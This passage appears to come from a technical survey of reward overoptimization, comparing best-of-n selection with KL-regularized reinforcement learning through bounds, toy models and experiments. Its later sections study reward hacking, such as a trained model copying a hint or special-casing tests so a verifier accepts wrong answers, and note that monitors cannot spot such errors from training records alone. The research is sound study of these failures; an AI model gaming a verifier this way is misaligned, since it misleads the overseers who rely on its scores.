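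*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* studies whether soft best-of-n, which selects less strictly, reduces the damage to true quality. Its bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the proxy's largest error on any answer. The bound for soft best-of-n replaces this with an average that gives large errors extra weight, and adds a term for the loss from selecting less strictly. If the proxy's error is 0.9 on one answer in 1,000 and zero on the rest, the largest squared error is 0.81, but the weighted average of squared errors is only 0.011 at a moderate strictness of 5. Softening should therefore help most when the errors are large and rare.

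This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that soft best-of-n does better. Both bounds also multiply the error by a factor that grows as the highest-scoring answers become rarer under the base policy. In the example, that factor is more than 30, so both bounds exceed the largest possible loss of 1.

The paper's experiment supports this more directly. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from Attaq, a data set for exposing harmful answers, and another language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. When the proxy was a weak reward model, harmlessness declined at large n under best-of-n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

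### One overrated output in a million

Best-of-n and the tilted policy diverge when the proxy greatly overrates a rare output. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to produce each of 1,000,001 outputs. A million are ordinary, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one is bad but has a proxy score of 100,000.

Best-of-1,000 returns the bad output only if it is among the 1,000 draws, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The size of its score makes no difference. For the tilted policy, the size matters a great deal:

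| Method | Bad output returned | Average score of the ordinary outputs returned |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.0001% | 50.0 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| Tilted policy, β = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| Tilted policy, β = 7,281 | 48% | 50.1 |
| Tilted policy, β = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |

The tilted policy in the fourth row has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, the same as best-of-1,000. It returns the bad output almost half the time but barely favors good ordinary outputs over poor ones. No value of β can raise the ordinary average to 90 without also making the bad output almost certain, because reaching 90 requires a β of about 10.

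Capping scores at 100 would solve the problem in this case. At β = 10, the bad output would then be only ten times as likely as under the base policy, or about 1 in 100,000.

Even a moderate overestimate of rare bad outputs can make them common after optimization. *How to post-train on a surrogate* analyses a base policy that rarely gives bad outputs and a proxy that rates them above good ones by a margin γ. Suppose bad outputs have a gold reward of −1 and a total probability of 1 in 1,000, good ones have a gold reward of 0, and γ is 1. The proxy's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is then only 0.004, but the tilted policy returns a bad output half the time at β = 0.145. If γ were 10, it would do so at β = 1.45, which is much weaker optimization. Best-of-n returns a bad output half the time at n = 693 for any positive γ.

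Ignoring the size of scores is a disadvantage when the sizes are accurate. If the output scored at 100,000 were truly that good, the tilted policy would produce it, while best-of-1,000 would miss it 99.9% of the time.

### The n-fold limit and quantilizers

The limit on best-of-n also bounds expected harm, for any proxy. If the base policy writes a disastrous answer once in 10 million draws, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in 10,000 uses. More generally, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most n times that of the base policy.

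The idea resembles the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the example with a million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% returns the bad output about 0.1% of the time, like best-of-1,000. Both rules make any output at most 1,000 times as likely, but a quantilizer ignores score differences above its threshold, whereas best-of-n still favors higher scores.

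The tilted policy has a comparable guarantee only if the scores have a limited range. With a range of R, no output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000.

These guarantees protect only against outputs that are rare under the base policy. If 1% of its answers are bad and the proxy scores them above the rest, best-of-100 will return a bad answer 63% of the time. The guarantee of at most a hundredfold increase doesn't help in this case, because it allows a rate of 100%.

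### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies with heavy-tailed errors. These errors let a policy reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, as the forum post on catastrophic Goodhart described.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward with little KL divergence by giving very high scores a small extra probability. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. A policy that returns answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead returns answers scoring above a million in 0.001% of cases, it gains at least as much with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Almost all its answers are unchanged, so gold reward need not improve. With such a reward, the constant that normalizes the tilted policy is infinite,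 and KL-regularized RL has no optimum. A language model has finitely many outputs of limited length, so real scores can only approximate this case.

Best-of-n can also fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a rule that accepts any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of accepted answers returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. The same happens with best-of-n as n grows, because its distribution is a mixture of such threshold rules.

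Independent errors can therefore produce a Goodhart curve under best-of-n. Suppose gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except that a random one in 10,000 answers gets a bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points:

| n | Answer with a bonus returned | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
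| 100,000 | almost always | about 0 |

Under the tilted policy, by contrast, gold reward keeps rising as β falls. The factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into one part for gold reward and one for the bonus. Because the two are independent, the distribution of gold reward shifts exactly as it would without any errors. However, large gains require a large KL divergence. At 5.9 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, the tilted policy returns answers with a bonus 62% of the time and has gained only 0.01 in gold reward. It needs about 20 nats to reach 2.93.

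Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for errors that have no upper limit. If error and gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward also has no upper limit, the tilted policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal-looking scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify.

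In a direct search for token sequences with very high scores, the best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would write it with probability about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

The tested reward models thus appeared light-tailed. This suggests that their errors are light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would have to cancel against heavy-tailed gold rewards to produce a light-tailed reward model. The evidence covers only two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the search could explore only a tiny part of the possible texts. Other rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, and capping a trading agent's reward would make it ignore the largest gains and losses.

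### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the downturns that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, because the features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

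With the same proxy, gold reward can peak higher and then fall more steeply under a threshold rule than under a tilted policy. In one of their examples, gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals gold reward for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive noise. Under the threshold rule, average gold reward peaks at 0.74 when the rule accepts the top 37% of answers and falls to 0.34 when it accepts only the top 5%. Under the tilted policy, it peaks at 0.46 and dips only to 0.43 before recovering.

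## Why a trained policy can depart from the ideal solution

Reinforcement learning may not reach the tilted policy. It changes a neural network's weights in many small steps, so the result depends on what the network can represent and on the path training takes. Best-of-n always samples from its ideal distribution, because the selection procedure defines that distribution.

### A dispute about selection and training

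In December 2022, several AI safety researchers argued over whether training damages true quality more than selection does, in the comments on a post by Buck Shlegeris (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. Shlegeris had written that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not seem worse to him than prompting a model or filtering its outputs, which here means selecting them by score.

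The commenter davidad disagreed. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In a base model's training text, answers that look well reasoned tend to be well reasoned, and the model keeps some of this correlation. According to davidad, reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by rewarding answers for looking well reasoned. Filtering leaves the model unchanged, so the answers that pass are more likely to have the quality the raters thought they were choosing.

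Shlegeris accepted the premises about raters and base models but doubted the rest. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution only reweights the base policy's outputs by their scores, and he saw no general reason for that to do more damage than best-of-n. He would have preferred an answer that didn't rely on the penalty. He later refined his position, saying that which method does worse at a given proxy reward depends on how scores and true quality are jointly distributed. The tilted policy does worse in the example of one overrated output in a million, which the commenter LawrenceC contributed to this thread.

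Others doubted that equally strong selection is safe. Erik Jenner suggested that filtering may seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's scores. LawrenceC added that matching 30 nats of optimization would take about 10¹³ samples, and that selection on this scale was not clearly safe. Rohin Shah expected selection to suffer more from extremal Goodhart, because training can change the mechanism that produces the outputs, while selection has to find ever more extreme samples. The only experimental evidence in the exchange was the 2022 comparison by Gao and colleagues, in which the two methods had similar gold reward at equal proxy reward, although the trained policy had moved further from the base policy.

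Jenner also gave an example with two correlated normal variables. Suppose that an answer's apparent quality and true quality each have a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. Choosing the best-looking of 1,000 answers raises apparent quality by 3.24 and true quality by 1.62 on average. A change in the model's weights could instead raise apparent quality by 3.24 and leave true quality unchanged. Jenner did not claim to know which kind of change RLHF makes.

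The KL penalty is smaller when looks and quality shift together than when looks shift alone. Shifting looks by 3.24 and quality by 1.62, as the tilted policy would, produces a divergence of 5.2 nats, while shifting only looks by 3.24 produces 7.0 nats. A penalized policy therefore does best by keeping the correlation between looks and quality, provided that the network can represent that solution and training finds it. Davidad's argument is strongest when one of these conditions fails.

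### A toy model of truth and persuasion

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a model in which the first condition fails. A language model has three submodules. A produces content that is both true and persuasive, B adds truth without persuasion, and C adds persuasion without truth. Their contributions a, b and c are normally distributed, and the model combines them with weights that are never negative and sum to 1:

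truth = w_A·a + w_B·b
persuasiveness = w_A·a + w_C·c.

The developer can measure only persuasiveness. Because a appears in the formulas for both persuasiveness and truth, more persuasive outputs are truer on average, so selecting for persuasiveness raises truth. If training changes only the weights, it maximizes average persuasiveness by putting all the weight on A or C, whichever is more persuasive on average.

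For example, let w_A = 0.4, w_B = 0.2 and w_C = 0.4, and let each submodule have a standard deviation of 1. B has a mean of 1. In the first case A has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 2, and in the second case these are reversed. The table gives average values:

| Method | Persuasiveness, both cases | Truth when C is stronger | Truth when A is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
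| Best-of-8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Tilted policy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Training the weights | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

At the same persuasiveness, training the weights removes all truth in one case and gives the best result in the other. The tilted policy does exactly as well as selection in both cases, so the objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning doesn't cause these differences. The model can't reach the tilted policy by changing only the three weights, because it would have to shift the distributions of a and c themselves.

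Marks also used the model to show how many samples best-of-n can need. If C's mean were 5, training would reach a persuasiveness of 5, but best-of-n would need more than 250,000 samples per answer to match it.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, objected that the result follows from a limit on the model's capabilities. Since the weights must sum to 1, the model can't freely increase both truth and persuasiveness, whereas selection avoids the limit by drawing many samples. He argued that with a KL penalty, only a limit of this kind can produce the mismatch. Without a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent, and he wasn't sure which method would do better. Marks replied that the fixed shape of the submodules matters more than the sum of the weights, and that he would not expect a real network to approximate the tilted distribution very well either. Both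 were uneasy about the assumption that capabilities compete for a fixed total, which, as Christiano noted, directly implies that fine-tuning trades truth against persuasion while selection can improve both.

Marks himself gave the strongest reason not to read much into the example. Selection never lowers true quality in it, but experiments do find overoptimization under best-of-n, so the example leaves out whatever causes that. He thought it was useful mainly for illustrating the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever causes high reward, while filtering uses only what is correlated with high reward.

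### Selection with a pass/fail verifier

The difference between selection and training can be proved for a verifier that only passes or fails an output. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. On a given prompt, it accepts the base policy's output with probability p, and a share q of the accepted outputs are wrong. The base policy's output is then correct with probability p(1 − q).

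With pass/fail rewards, as explained earlier, best-of-n with random tie-breaking and the exact tilted policy both leave the relative probabilities of accepted outputs unchanged. The share of accepted errors therefore stays at q. Best-of-n returns an accepted output unless all n draws fail, so its correctness becomes

(1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

which never falls as n grows. With p = 20%, q = 30% and n = 16, acceptance rises from 20% to 97% and correctness from 14% to 68%. The exact tilted policy with β = 0.20 gives the same result.

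In this example, selection still raises accepted errors from 6% to 29% of all outputs, and correctness can never exceed 70%. But neither best-of-n nor the exact tilt can produce a Goodhart curve here, because correctness on each prompt either rises with acceptance or stays at zero.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can rise across a set of prompts even though it stays constant on each prompt. Suppose a verifier rejects no correct outputs. On an easy prompt, it accepts 80% of outputs, and 5% of those accepted are wrong. On a hard prompt, it accepts 5% of outputs, and 80% of those accepted are wrong. With n = 64, almost every returned output is accepted on both prompts. The hard prompt then supplies nearly half of the accepted outputs, which raises the overall share of errors among them from 9% at n = 1 to 42%. Average correctness also rises, from 39% to 57%, so a growing overall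 share of accepted errors is not enough to show that training has departed from the ideal solution.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the verifier also rejects correct outputs, selection lowers correctness whenever rejected outputs are correct more often than accepted ones. If selection breaks ties by another rule, such as taking the shortest accepted output, the share of errors can change on a single prompt.

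### When gradient training favors accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes training against such a verifier. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines the reward. The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

In the paper's smallest example, one prompt has three possible outputs: one correct, one accepted error and one rejected. Each output has its own adjustable parameter, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities. The gradient for an accepted output is proportional to its current probability, so training strengthens the more common one faster. If p_G is the probability of the correct output and p_H that of the accepted error, the log-odds of an error against a correct answer, ln(p_H/p_G), change at the rate

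(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

The share of accepted errors therefore grows exactly when errors are more common than correct answers. The table shows the share of correct outputs when the example is followed to high acceptance from two starting points, and compares it with the share under selection, or equivalently under the exact tilt.

| Acceptance | Selection, from 14% correct and 6% errors | Training, same start | Selection, from 6% correct and 14% errors | Training, same start |
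|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| 71% | 49% | 58% | 21% | 12% |
| 94% | 66% | 86% | 28% | 8% |
| 98% | 69% | 94% | 30% | 5% |

Training does better than selection from the first starting point. From the second, training produces a Goodhart curve, in which correctness doubles to 12% and then falls below its starting value while acceptance keeps rising. The verifier and its errors are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the method of optimization.

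In a real network, the same weights affect many outputs, and the condition is more complicated. Moya and colleagues divide all outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group they define a score s, the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. It points in the direction in weight space that raises the group's probability fastest. The log-odds of errors against correct answers then change at the rate

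p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²],

where p and q are now the acceptance rate and the share of accepted errors over all prompts. The share of errors grows if and only if the sum in square brackets is positive.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the weight changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, when a model learns to write code that passes tests, leakage may be positive if this learning also makes special-casing the tests easier, but it may be negative and limit accepted errors if the learning mostly strengthens general programming skill.

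The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so the more common they are, the more the gradient favors them. This is the feedback loop described at the start for PPO, with a precise condition for when it dominates. Because the scores change during training, the condition can hold at first and fail later.

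Total acceptance grows along with the share of errors, so correctness falls only when the loss from the larger share of errors exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

### Tests on bandits and a language model

The team first tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which a policy chooses one response to each prompt and receives a reward at once. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. All responses shared the policy's four trainable parameters, and the team could calculate every gradient exactly. At the start of training, two thirds of the policy's responses were accepted. The table gives the values of the two terms at that point.

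| Initial share of errors among accepted responses | Leakage | Hack bias | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | falls |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | rises briefly, then falls |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | rises |

The three rows with an initial share of 30% differ only in the features of the rejected responses. Whether training goes wrong therefore depends on how the policy represents the outputs that the verifier rejects, not only on how often the verifier errs. Best-of-n would raise correctness in all five cases, including from 33% towards 50% in the third.

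In the language-model test, Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% answers that it rejects, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

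If the starting model had reproduced the training mixture on every prompt, half of its accepted answers would have been correct, and best-of-n accuracy would have approached 50%. This comparison is rough because the experiment didn't include best-of-n. The hint also made the error unusually easy to learn, since copying is simpler than applying the rules. The experiment shows that training can nearly eliminate correct answers even when the verifier accepts them all, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

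### What a KL penalty and audits can do

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow from the base policy, the divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. This bound also limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change. For p₀ = 20% and β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.08 nats, and the probability of accepted errors can change by at most 20 percentage points. But a penalty that strong leaves little room for improvement, since the exact tilt would raise acceptance only from 20% to 22%.

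In the example with three outputs, any KL penalty would eventually bring the share of errors back to its starting value, because the tilted policy is the only optimum and the three parameters can represent it. A larger network may not reach the tilted policy within a normal training run, and may be unable to represent it.

The paper proves that no monitor can detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts from the training record alone, whatever the true answers are. The verifier gives these errors the same reward as correct answers, so the record of prompts, answers, rewards and weight changes would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor with other knowledge of the task may still detect the errors, for example by recognizing a copied hint in an answer.

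Moya's team therefore added audits, which check whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method lowers the probability of audited errors, but only through weight changes that, to a first approximation, leave the acceptance rate unchanged. The probability it takes from accepted errors therefore goes to correct answers. In the digit task, where the audits were always right, the method raised final correctness to 97.2% when the team audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

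### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's answers to a prompt. If likely answers all get nearly the same score, policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO get little training signal, even if the tiny differences are in the right order.

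The paper proves that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Suppose three answers have gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Best-of-n makes the same choices with either set of scores. But the reward model's scores have 10,000 times less variance, so the theorem's lower bound on training time is about 22 times higher.

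In reinforcement learning, a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order can still raise gold reward quickly if it scores one excellent answer far above the rest. For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Some of this follows from the ideal solution, since the tilted policy also depends on the size of the scores. Razin and colleagues add that training can be slow even when the policy it would eventually reach is good. Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not fix this, because it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a limited number of answers. It did not change the results in preliminary experiments.

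The main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The gold reward was another reward model. The team trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from an existing data set. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. Four of these proxies and the gold reward itself had the following properties, after the team had put all scores on a common scale:

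| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing data set | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed gold reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted this gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the team designed to have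 low variance, so the exact values mean little.

The main advantage of high variance was speed. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long a developer trains.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give one language model's typical answers widely different scores and another's nearly the same score. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate and did not raise gold reward to match.

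### Benchmark scores for selection and for PPO

The same difference appears when developers choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor and tested how well it predicts results for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Its questions cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills, and most require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four.

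For best-of-n, one language model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and 113 reward models selected among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they selected. Best-of-16 is less than 2 nats from the base policy, so this result covers only mild selection.

In the PPO experiments, the same language model was trained with each of 17 reward models and a KL penalty. The starting policy averaged 54.1 points over nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. A very low benchmark score was a rough sign that a reward model would produce a poor policy. But reward models that suited the training set-up produced policies about as good as the DPO version, with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5.

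Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with high benchmark scores worked poorly in PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in lineage had the larger effect, and several of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. The researchers advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

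The experiment does not establish why lineage matters. Possible reasons include low reward variance on the policy's answers and errors that the policy learns to exploit. The team reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any decline after the peak, so readers can't use the scores to tell slow learning from overoptimization.

These results give weaker support for predicting one method's results from another's than those of Kim and colleagues, who found that the damage under best-of-n accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. This may be partly because Kim's team measured each reward model on answers from the policy they went on to train, while a general benchmark uses a fixed set of answers from other models.
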